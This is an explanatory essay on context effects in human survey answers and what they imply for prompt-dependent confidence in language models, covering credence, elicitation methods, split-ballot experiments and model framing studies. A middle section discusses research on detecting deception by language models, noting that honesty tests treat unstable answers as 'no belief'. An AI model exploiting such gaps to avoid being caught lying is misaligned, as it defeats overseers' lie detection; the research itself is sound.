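# Context effects in human judgment and what they imply about prompt-dependent confidence in language models

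## Why does it matter that a model's confidence changes with the prompt?

A context effect is a change in an answer caused by a question's wording, its position, the response options or the surrounding text, when the substance of the question stays the same. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied context effects in people for decades. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show them too. These models take in a text, called the prompt, and continue it. When a prompt asks how likely a statement is to be true, rewording the question can change the number in the reply. Developers and researchers would like to treat that number as the strength of a belief, and several tests for lying in AI systems rely on the assumption that a model has beliefs.

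### Credence and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually a number from 0 to 1. A person who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the standard requirement on credences, which philosophers call Probabilism. List the ways the world might be, so that exactly one of them is the case. The credences in these possibilities may not be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum over the possibilities in which it is true. Three rules follow:

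- The credences in A and in not-A sum to 1.
- "A and B" is never more probable than A alone, since every possibility in which both hold is one in which A holds.
- Two descriptions that are true in exactly the same possibilities get the same credence.

The Dutch book argument, a classic defence of such rules, is based on betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, and will pay for bets in proportion. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she has spent $105 to collect $100. The argument also supports the rule about equivalent descriptions. An agent that buys a ticket for $75 under one description and sells it for $60 under another loses $15 whether or not the ticket pays out. Critics point out that a person who hates gambling may refuse a bet she expects to win, but the argument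 does show that an agent that acts on incoherent credences can lose money.

Coherence differs from calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets 70% of a test right and attaches "70%" to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated on that test, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers to trust. If asked about both a statement and its denial, it would also break the first of the three rules, because the two probabilities would sum to 1.4.

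### Reading confidence off a model

Nobody can look up a credence in a model's weights, so researchers rely on elicitation, meaning any procedure that gets a person or a model to reveal a belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish the usual methods with a question about a film: did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*? (He did.)

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. If the prompt is "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and the model replies "75%", its verbalized confidence is 0.75.

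Another method estimates confidence by counting how often a model gives each answer to the same prompt. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same prompt can yield different replies. If 95 of 100 replies to "Who directed Fight Club?" name Fincher, the estimated confidence in that answer is 0.95. If only 40 do, with 35 naming Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40.

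The remaining method uses the token probability directly instead of a lottery. Given "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", a model might assign a probability of 0.75 to "True" as the next token, and the researcher takes that as the model's credence.

To use verbalized confidence, we must assume that the model can assess its own uncertainty and put it into numbers. To use answer counts, we must assume that variation between replies reflects uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues call this second assumption sampling faithfulness and say it is usually left unstated. Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would guarantee it, and they add that the user's sampling settings, such as temperature, change how much the replies vary.

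The methods also disagree in practice. Matta and colleagues tested all of them on Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open Chinese model, using short factual questions. Verbalized confidence and token probabilities clustered at the extremes, mostly near certainty, while agreement among 16 sampled answers covered the whole range. Given one right and one wrong answer, agreement ranked the right one higher about 83% of the time, compared with 60% for token probabilities, 56% for verbalized confidence, and 50% for chance. This is only one model, but it shows that "the model's confidence" has no definite meaning unless you specify the method.

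### From token probabilities to credences

Token probabilities look like the most promising raw material, since they are already probabilities and come straight from the model's internals. The trouble, as *Are language models rational?* (2024) puts it, is that they concern the next token and not the strength of a belief. To get from one to the other takes what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle, a rule that converts probabilities over words into a credence in a proposition. They try out several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns these probabilities to the first token of its reply to "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?":

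| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "yes", "sure", "absolutely" | 0.15 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.15 |
| "probably", "perhaps", "unsure" | 0.08 |
| anything else, such as "triangle" | 0.02 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence in a proposition with the probability it assigns to "Yes", here 0.60. The principle fails because "sure" and "absolutely" affirm the proposition just as well, and there is no good reason to ignore them.

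The additive principle sets the credence in a claim to the total probability of all affirmative tokens, which is 0.75 here. The same method gives its denial a credence of 0.15. These add up to 0.90 rather than the 1 that the complement rule requires, because some probability always goes to words that neither affirm nor deny.

The normalised principle repairs this by dividing the affirmative share by the affirmative and negative shares together:

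credence = P(yes-words) / [P(yes-words) + P(no-words)] = 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 0.83

The justification is that only words with a relevant meaning count as evidence, so "triangle" drops out. "Probably" and "unsure" also drop out, but they express an attitude to the proposition, so by the same reasoning they should count. Including them is difficult because there are then two scales, the probability of a word and the degree of confidence that the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine, say, 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". One could assign "probably" a value of 0.7 and take a weighted average, but the choice of 0.7 would also need to be justified.

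Their last objection matters most here. Even a perfect rule for combining words would take its input from one prompt, and equivalent prompts give different probabilities. If "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" leads to 0.83 and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" leads to 0.90, a bridge principle has to favour one wording without any reason to do so. A principle that covered all equivalent wordings at once might avoid this problem, but the philosophers say it is at best unclear what it would look like.

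Keeling and Street's July 2024 paper makes a philosophical argument. It reports no experiments, and it doesn't establish a result about current models. They consider it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They question whether measurements of a model's confidence show what it believes. Their last objection would not apply to a model whose probabilities stayed the same across equivalent prompts, though the puzzle about "probably" would remain.

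In some open models, confidence changes a lot with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five such models had given to questions from four datasets and varied only the text before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Most of the resulting change in how token scores compared with verbalized confidence came from the instruction. Part of the low score after a bare question may have little to do with doubt, because a chat model that isn't told to be brief may well start with a full sentence, which makes a terse answer improbable however confident the model is. This is a problem with token probabilities, which mix the form of an answer with its content. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your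 Doubts*, conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in its output.

### What depends on a stable credence

For some purposes, this doesn't matter. An engineer who needs a number that predicts errors, so that doubtful questions can go to a stronger model or a person, can use any well-calibrated signal, whether or not it corresponds to a belief.

Honesty requires more than calibration. A model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person, and Keeling and Street point out that developers have explicitly said this would not be enough. They want the model to report its own confidence. Anthropic sets such a standard in *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses in training its model Claude. A passage quoted in Meaning Alignment's *Model Integrity and Character* states that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes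 to be true and should try to have calibrated uncertainty. Checking whether a model meets that standard requires some independent way of knowing what it believes.

Researchers who study lying also need to establish what a model believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Did you lie?* (2026) notes that unless the model's belief is established, a false statement could equally be an error or a sign of uncertainty.

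Most tests of whether a model is lying treat an answer as the model's belief only if the model gives it consistently. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test of honesty, puts each model under pressure to say something false and separately asks it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A statement under pressure that contradicts the neutral answers counts as a lie. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model is treated as having "no belief" on the point, and its statement does not count as a lie. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives an unstable model fewer opportunities to be caught lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a "default belief", a stance that the model's ordinary assistant persona repeats in five samples out of five. All five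 samples use the same wording, so they show that the answer is stable under random sampling, but not whether it stays the same when the question is paraphrased.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and ordinary follow-up questions rarely shook the claim. It held to the claim less firmly when instructed to *pretend* to be Qwen. The researchers suspect that the first instruction had changed the model's belief, in which case its answer was false but honest. So when a model contradicts itself between two prompts, it may be lying, it may have changed its belief for a reason the prompt supplied, or the wording alone may have changed its answer. Only the last is a context effect,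 and a lie detector has to distinguish it from the other two.

### Random noise and systematic bias

How much harm a context effect does depends on the kind of error behind it. One can write any report of confidence as

report = credence + bias + noise

Averaging over many repetitions cancels random noise but leaves systematic bias. If a model answers the *Fight Club* question 100 times and nearly all the replies lie between 93% and 97%, the scatter is noise, and the average of 95% is a better reading than any single reply. If a reworded question brings 100 replies around 80%, repeating either prompt will only measure its own average more precisely. At least one of the two averages contains bias, and the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which. The equation also assumes that the model has a credence its reports can differ from, which is the point in dispute.

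When confidence is measured by sampling answers, there is evidence that the differences between prompts are more than noise. Matta and colleagues found that paraphrasing a factual question changed the agreement-based confidence of their Qwen model by 0.163 on average. With only 16 samples per prompt, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.14 on a question whose true agreement rate is one half. Their check on sample size is more persuasive. Going from 4 samples to 16 should roughly halve any gap due to chance, but across six models the gap grew from 0.438 to 0.508.

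Verbalized confidence looks steadier. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between verbalized confidence before and after the request for an answer is reworded, and 0.91 when the request for confidence is reworded. These high correlations are evidence against the idea that stated confidence is arbitrary. But a correlation cannot detect a uniform shift, because it would still be perfect if a new wording lowered every reported confidence by 0.2. Steady confidence can also be uninformative. In the study by Matta and colleagues, verbalized confidence moved by only 0.025 between paraphrases, largely because it was close to 1 whatever the question.

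We credit people with degrees of belief even though their reports of what they think, and of how sure they are, depend on context. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) holds that an agent that violates the axioms of probability lacks the capacity for robust probabilistic reasoning, but by that standard people lack it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that every human being is a counterexample to the Bayesian norms, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, observe that the contradictions critics find in language models are all present in humans. The question to test is whether the instability of language models is of the same kind. If it is, they too can have degrees of belief without giving the same number to every prompt.

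## How far do survey answers move with wording and order?

To judge whether models are unstable in the way people are, we need to know how unstable people are. Survey researchers have measured this since about 1940 with split-ballot experiments. They divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of the questionnaire and compare the answers. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance comes from the questionnaire. Each person sees only one version, so the method shows how far a population's answers move, but not which individuals would have answered differently.

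### Forbidding and not allowing

The best-known wording experiment is Donald Rugg's, published in 1941. When one group of Americans was asked whether the United States should allow speeches against democracy, 62% said no. When another group was asked whether the country should forbid them, only 46% said yes. The two answers seem to support the same policy, yet they differ by 16 percentage points. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the same asymmetry in American surveys of the 1970s, and their 1981 book on survey questions collects many such experiments.

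Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated Rugg's experiment as part of a project that reran classic studies with 6,344 people in 36 samples. Their statistics for it imply a gap of around 70 points, which is too far from Rugg's 16 to rely on.

The same project offers firmer evidence on a famous framing effect. Participants imagine a disease that will kill 600 people and choose between a safe programme, whose outcome is certain, and a gamble. One group reads that the safe programme will save 200 people, the other that 400 people will die under it. The outcome is the same, but people choose the safe programme more often when they read about lives saved. Klein and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large). They found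 an effect of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's original 1981 experiment, so the effect is real but perhaps half as big as it first seemed.

### The question that came before

In a 1948 experiment by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist reporters to send news back home. 37% said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness, which makes it awkward for someone who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters to keep Russian ones out.

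Later versions produced smaller shifts. Schuman and Presser's 1980 repeat found a considerably smaller effect, according to *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018). Klein and colleagues, who used North Korea as the other country for Americans, found a d of 0.30, or about 15 percentage points at most. Only about a third of their samples showed a significant effect, but most had around 100 people, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

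A 1947 Gallup poll shows the pattern more fully. Gallup asked 2,634 Americans whether labour unions should be free to spend money on election campaigns, and whether businesses should. The table gives the share who said yes.

| Order of questions | Unions may spend | Businesses may spend |
|---|---|---|
| Unions first | 23% | 24% |
| Businesses first | 16% | 13% |

Among people who had not yet answered the other question, support was ten points higher for unions than for businesses. Whichever question came first, though, the two answers nearly matched, because the second moved towards the first, an effect researchers call assimilation.

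Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 samples from ten countries. In the United States, the shifts were 5 to 6 points. If even-handedness is the cause, question order should make no difference where people already view unions and businesses alike. It made no difference in the four samples where they did (two German, one Norwegian, one Swedish). In the seven samples where views differed, the expected shift appeared everywhere but Iceland. These results are good support for the explanation because it predicts where the effect should be missing.

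Answers can also move apart, which is called a contrast effect. In 1979 Schuman and Presser asked roughly 300 Americans whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. 61% said yes when this question came first, but 48% did when it followed a question about abortion in cases where the baby probably has a serious defect. Support for legal abortion in the case of a defect was 83 to 84% in either order. In the later surveys, the drop appeared in every country except Japan and reached 21 points in Germany.

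Its cause is less clear. After the question about a defect, people may assume the next question concerns only healthy pregnancies, which rules out one good reason for abortion. Alternatively, not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason after a serious defect, as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Both explanations require people to find the defect the more compelling reason. In Norway, however, 86% accepted each reason when it came first, and support for the married woman still fell by 11 points after the question about a defect. Stark and colleagues treat this as a challenge to both explanations. It may not be decisive, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't record how compelling a person finds a reason. The first explanation also has evidence against it from 1985, when researchers asked people to explain their views on the married woman's case and nobody mentioned birth defects.

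Order changed comparisons between countries much less than it changed the percentages. For the four questions on abortion and campaign spending, countries' results in the two orders correlated at between 0.91 and 0.99. A researcher can therefore use either order to find which countries are more permissive, but the share of Germans who would permit the married woman's abortion was 78% in one order and 57% in the other.

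### Answer options and scales

The order of the possible answers can matter too. In 1984, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a large American survey, showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, compared 905 people who saw the standard list with 446 who saw it in reverse. The share of people who chose honesty was 66% when it was third on the card and 48% when it was eleventh. The share who chose good manners fell from 26% when it was first to 10% when it was last, and its overall rank fell from fifth to eleventh. Qualities near the middle of the list hardly changed in popularity.

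Krosnick and Alwin attribute the advantage of early options partly to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. Someone reading a long list of admirable qualities can stop at the first three that will do. As this explanation predicts, the effect was stronger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, people have the most time to think about the last one, so the advantage should shift to the end of the list. People who saw the standard card were better educated, which was a flaw in the design, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably hid part of the effect. They also note that many earlier experiments had found no response-order effect at all. In their own study, order made almost no difference when people went on to pick the three least important qualities.

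Rating scales can shift reports of behaviour as well as opinions. In a 1983 German experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours when they were given the lower scale. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment and found an effect almost identical to the original, with a d of about 0.5.

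In *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?*, Schwarz and Strack (2014) objected that the replication reused the old German scales, even though both had become low ones by 2013, when the average American watched about five hours of television a day. The replicators answered that most of their participants were students, who watch much less, and that the effect varied between samples no more than expected by chance. Whichever side is right, the effect still appeared thirty years later in a different population.

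Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reports that people may answer differently when the same eleven-point scale is numbered from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10. They take negative numbers to mean the opposite of a quality and zero to mean its absence. People also tend to choose from the listed answers even when the best one is missing and they are free to add it.

Only some kinds of context have large effects on people's answers. Klein and colleagues found large anchoring effects, with d between 1.2 and 2.4, when people estimated quantities such as the population of Chicago after seeing a figure that was clearly too low or too high. But two experiments with incidental images failed to replicate, with both effects close to zero. Photographs containing an American flag did not make Americans' political answers more conservative, and a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions did not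 make people more supportive of the existing social system.

### The quantum question equality

Some order effects follow a surprisingly exact rule. Take two yes-or-no questions, A and B, and put them to one group in the order A, B and to another in the order B, A. The rule concerns the people whose two answers differ:

P(A yes, then B no) + P(A no, then B yes) = P(B yes, then A no) + P(B no, then A yes)

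Everyone else gives the same answer twice, so the share who do so must also be equal in the two orders. A Gallup poll of September 1997, which Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, analysed, asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, the results were:

| Answers | Clinton first | Gore first |
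|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 48.99% | 56.25% |
| Only Clinton honest | 4.47% | 2.55% |
| Only Gore honest | 17.67% | 19.91% |
| Neither honest | 28.86% | 21.30% |

Question order clearly affected Gore's rating, which was 76% when he came first and 67% when he came after Clinton. Yet the share of people who judged the two men differently was 22.14% in one order and 22.46% in the other. With about 440 people per group, chance would typically produce a gap of nearly three points, so the close match is partly luck.

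Wang and Busemeyer derived the rule from the mathematics of quantum theory, without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. Their model represents a person's state of belief as an arrow of length 1. In the simplest case, the arrow lies in a plane with two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no" about Clinton. A second pair of perpendicular axes, rotated from the first by an angle θ, represents the same answers about Gore. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Giving an answer moves the arrow onto that answer's axis.

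Suppose someone has just said yes about Clinton. The arrow now makes an angle θ with "yes" for Gore, so the person says yes again with probability cos²θ and no with probability sin²θ. After a no about Clinton, the probability of switching to yes is also sin²θ. The second answer therefore differs from the first with probability sin²θ, whichever man comes first. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the probability of a yes is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each is asked about first, and θ is 45 degrees. The probability for whichever man comes second is 0.50, which is a large order effect, but in either order half the people answer the two questions differently. A plane is too simple to represent real opinions, but the general proof covers any number of dimensions.

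The rule has no adjustable parameters, so the data could easily have contradicted it. Wang and Busemeyer found no significant departure from it in five of six data sets. The exception was a poll about two disgraced baseball players, where the gap was 15 points. Interviewers in that poll gave background information before each question, so the preceding answer was not the only thing that had changed, and the model does not apply. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and found strong support. According to Inside Science, a news service, 66 of these surveys came from the Pew Research Center, and the rule held wherever the two questions followed each other directly. The rule holds trivially where order has no effect, so only surveys with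 a real order effect test it.

The regularity is better established than the quantum explanation. In *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments*, Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018) propose models based on ordinary probability, in which people sometimes repeat a choice. Suppose, in a simple version, that 32% of people have different views of the two politicians, and that everyone repeats their first answer to the second question with probability 0.3, whatever they think. Then 0.7 × 32%, or 22.4%, give different answers in either order. The second answer also moves towards the first, as it did for Clinton and Gore. This version can't produce contrast effects, but it satisfies the equality using only ordinary probability, so the equality alone is no evidence for quantum probability. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) discusses work by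 Costello and Watts, who also derive order effects from classical probability with added noise.

The quantum model also has trouble with repeated questions. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2014) argues that people who answer A, then B, then A again usually repeat their first answer, and that the standard theory cannot account for both this repetition and an order effect. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested such sequences on 325 people and report that an intervening question makes the repeated answer less certain, as the model requires. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) still supports the quantum approach. It holds that order effects are not biases to correct, and cites confirmations of the equality in perception and memory as well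 as attitudes. Further confirmations cannot settle whether the quantum model is right while classical models make the same prediction.

### When the wording is evidence

Many context effects look less like mistakes if we remember that someone chose the form of the question. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is being relevant and informative. Schwarz applied this idea to surveys. People rarely remember how much television they watch, so they estimate, and they assume that the researcher built the scale around what is normal. Schwarz and Strack report that scale effects grow when people need to estimate more and shrink when something casts doubt on the scale's relevance. Carelessness alone is hard to square with either finding. The inference can still mislead people in a split-ballot experiment, which assigns scales at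 random. The two groups watch about the same amount of television, so if their answers differ, at least one group's answers are distorted.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie made a related argument about framing in 2006, under the name "information leakage". Two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener can reasonably infer something about the glass's past from that wording. Similarly, saying that a programme will save 200 people may suggest that the speaker recommends it. Asking whether to forbid speeches against democracy may suggest that they are now legal, while asking whether to allow them may suggest that they are not. Forbidding also means taking action, and a person can decline to endorse such speeches without wanting a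 law against them.

If this is right, a person can give different answers to equivalent questions without being incoherent. The rule that equivalent descriptions get the same credence assumes the same evidence, but the choice of description is itself evidence.

The conversational account has had at least one serious failure. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, found that people's satisfaction with their relationships and with life as a whole correlated much more strongly when the question about relationships came first. They used conversational norms to explain when this happens and when it doesn't. In *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a larger successor to the 2014 project, the difference between the two question orders was close to zero and in the opposite direction. The effect of the television scales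 replicated well, so the account is better supported there.

It also leaves some effects unexplained. The question about American reporters gives people no new facts about Communist ones. It reminds them of fairness, a consideration they may well endorse but had overlooked, and changing an answer for that reason is not obviously an error. The effect of reversing a list is harder to defend. It was strongest among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, which fits a shortcut better than a subtle inference that the researcher had listed the most important qualities first.

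## Are language models moved by the same changes of wording?

Some changes to a question shift people's answers in a predictable direction and by a typical amount, while other changes don't. A human-like model would respond to the same changes, in the same direction and by a similar amount. A changed answer alone therefore doesn't show that a model is behaving like a person.

### Survey biases and typos

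Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 in raw form, the same three as chat models, a variant called Solar, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They reworded Pew survey questions in ways that shift people's answers. One change replaced "allow" with "forbid". Others invited agreement ("Wouldn't you agree that..."), reversed the options, added or removed a middle option, or added "don't know". They sampled 50 answers to each version from each model.

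As a control, they also added typos that should barely affect people, such as swapping two letters in a word or scrambling all but its first and last letters. The two kinds of change gave 2,578 pairs of questions.

Replacing "allow" with "forbid" moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 25 points in the same direction as people's, which looks like Rugg's 1941 result. But the control, scrambling letters in the same questions, moved them by 23 points in the other direction. Because misspelling alone caused a shift almost as large, the 25-point shift is weak evidence that the model responds to "forbid" as people do.

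No model matched people on all five rewrites. The largest raw Llama 2 came closest, moving in the human direction on four of them, by 2 to 12 points. The raw Llama 2 models moved 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction from people on the "forbid" rewrite. A preference for the letter A could alone explain this, since option A was "yes" in both versions. The chat models reacted less than the raw ones to most survey rewrites and more to typos.

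The experiment has weaknesses. Tjuatja and colleagues did not put these questions to people, and relied on earlier research for the claim that typos don't change people's answers. Some pairs of questions also differ in more than wording. In one published example, the original question is about advertisers using facial recognition and the rewrite is about employers using it.

An ordinary paraphrase is a better control than a typo. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrases as a control when testing three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) on moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas with two options. Retelling the story to bring out different values reversed 36 to 47% of decisions, compared with 18 to 22% for a plain paraphrase. More vivid wording reversed no more decisions than a paraphrase did. So some changes of wording affect these models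 more than others, although even a plain paraphrase reversed about one decision in five. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of values, because the retellings always favoured the option the model had first rejected. They also kept the facts only loosely the same. One, for example, changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate".

### Agreement and the word "no"

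People tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a bias called acquiescence, which Krosnick puts at about 10%. Braun (2025) tested language models for it in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, using 37,975 question variations about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked, for example, whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The table shows how often each model's English answers amounted to the first option, here "valid".

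| Model | Neutral | "Is it...?" | "Do you agree...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The last column doesn't fit this well, because accepting the statement there means answering "no", and all five models did so less often than they accepted it in the neutral version. The counts fit better with a tendency to reject the statement, however the question is worded. The neutral version always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option could also account for part of the drop. On any of these readings, the models did not show human acquiescence.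 In German and Polish there was no consistent pattern.

Later work suggests that whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no" varies by model. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models, most of them open, questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Most models had a fixed preference for one answer. Only nine beat chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

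Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, ten in all. The models judged actions in moral dilemmas, and the question was sometimes "Do you approve?" and sometimes "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

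pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

A model that endorses an action 90% of the time when the question uses "approve" and 50% of the time when it uses "oppose" has a pull of 0.4 and a stance of 0.4 in favour. A model that endorses the action equally often under both wordings has a pull of zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had a pull of −0.91, close to the minimum of −1. Huang also varied which answer came first, and attributed −0.70 of this pull to the words "yes" and "no" and −0.21 to their position. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08, but when the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. This tendency looks more like human acquiescence than anything in Braun's data. A yes-or-no test can miss it because a bias against the word "yes" can cancel it out.

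The models' moral views could still be measured despite these biases, and much of the instability came from the yes-or-no format. When Huang had the models rate each action on numerical scales, in 24 equivalent versions, the typical spread between versions was only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings also agreed well with decisions that the models wrote out in their own words.

The order of the options also matters. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, reports that Rupprecht and colleagues ran 334,800 simulated interviews with 18 models and found that almost all the models favoured later options. People who read a list tend to favour early options, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if a prompt were like a printed questionnaire. The shifts can also be large. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports that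 reversing the response scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Gains, losses and votes

Gain-loss framing shifts many models' choices in the same direction as people's. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick four stories like the disease problem, each in both wordings. All six models chose the safe option less often when the story described losses, with drops ranging from 27 points for Gemini to 79 for Llama. In five of the six, the effect was larger than the one Klein and colleagues measured in people, which was about 30 points at most. But in a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, conversational models were sensitive to the frame and reasoning models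 were not.

Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read cards with further details before choosing. With two cards, the gap shrank in every model. With four, it fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o mini. The reduction is hard to interpret because most of the details counted against the gamble, which gave the models a new reason to choose the safe option under either wording. The 198 students who answered the same stories don't provide a clean comparison, because their gain and loss stories had different topics and always came in the same order.

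The experiment may also be in a model's training data. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B showed the framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment, and otherwise preferred the sure option. When the experiment was named, the model may have been reproducing a well-known result rather than weighing losses more heavily than gains.

Studies that record only choices can miss changes in confidence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that a model called Jev chose the gamble in only 15 of 500 responses when the outcomes were described as losses. Yet its stated probability for the gamble was 34 points higher on average than when the same outcomes were described as gains.

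The framing study that tested the most models had no human comparison group. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a hypothetical vote. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless about half of the voters choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses when the prompt stressed that choosing A guarantees survival, and in 68.8% when it stressed that everyone survives if most people choose B. The share choosing B rose from 0% to 100% in the Mistral family but only from 25% to 35% in the DeepSeek family.

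This is strong evidence that models respond to wording, but weaker evidence that they are irrational, because the best choice depends on what other people will do. If everyone reads the same text, a version that highlights "everyone will survive" gives each reader some reason to expect more votes for B. The study also has only one pair of prompts, so it can't show which difference between them mattered.

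### The order of questions

Kang tried to test the quantum question equality on a small model, Qwen3-4B. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model gave nearly all its probability to one answer. The answers varied too little to show how question order affects them, so whether models follow the rule remains open.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) compares order effects in models and people more directly. In the task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor (the prior), then estimated again given that one of the two had performed surgery (the posterior). The models also estimated what share of doctors and what share of nurses perform surgery (the likelihoods), either first or last. The human data came from 294 people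 who had done the same task in a 2019 study.

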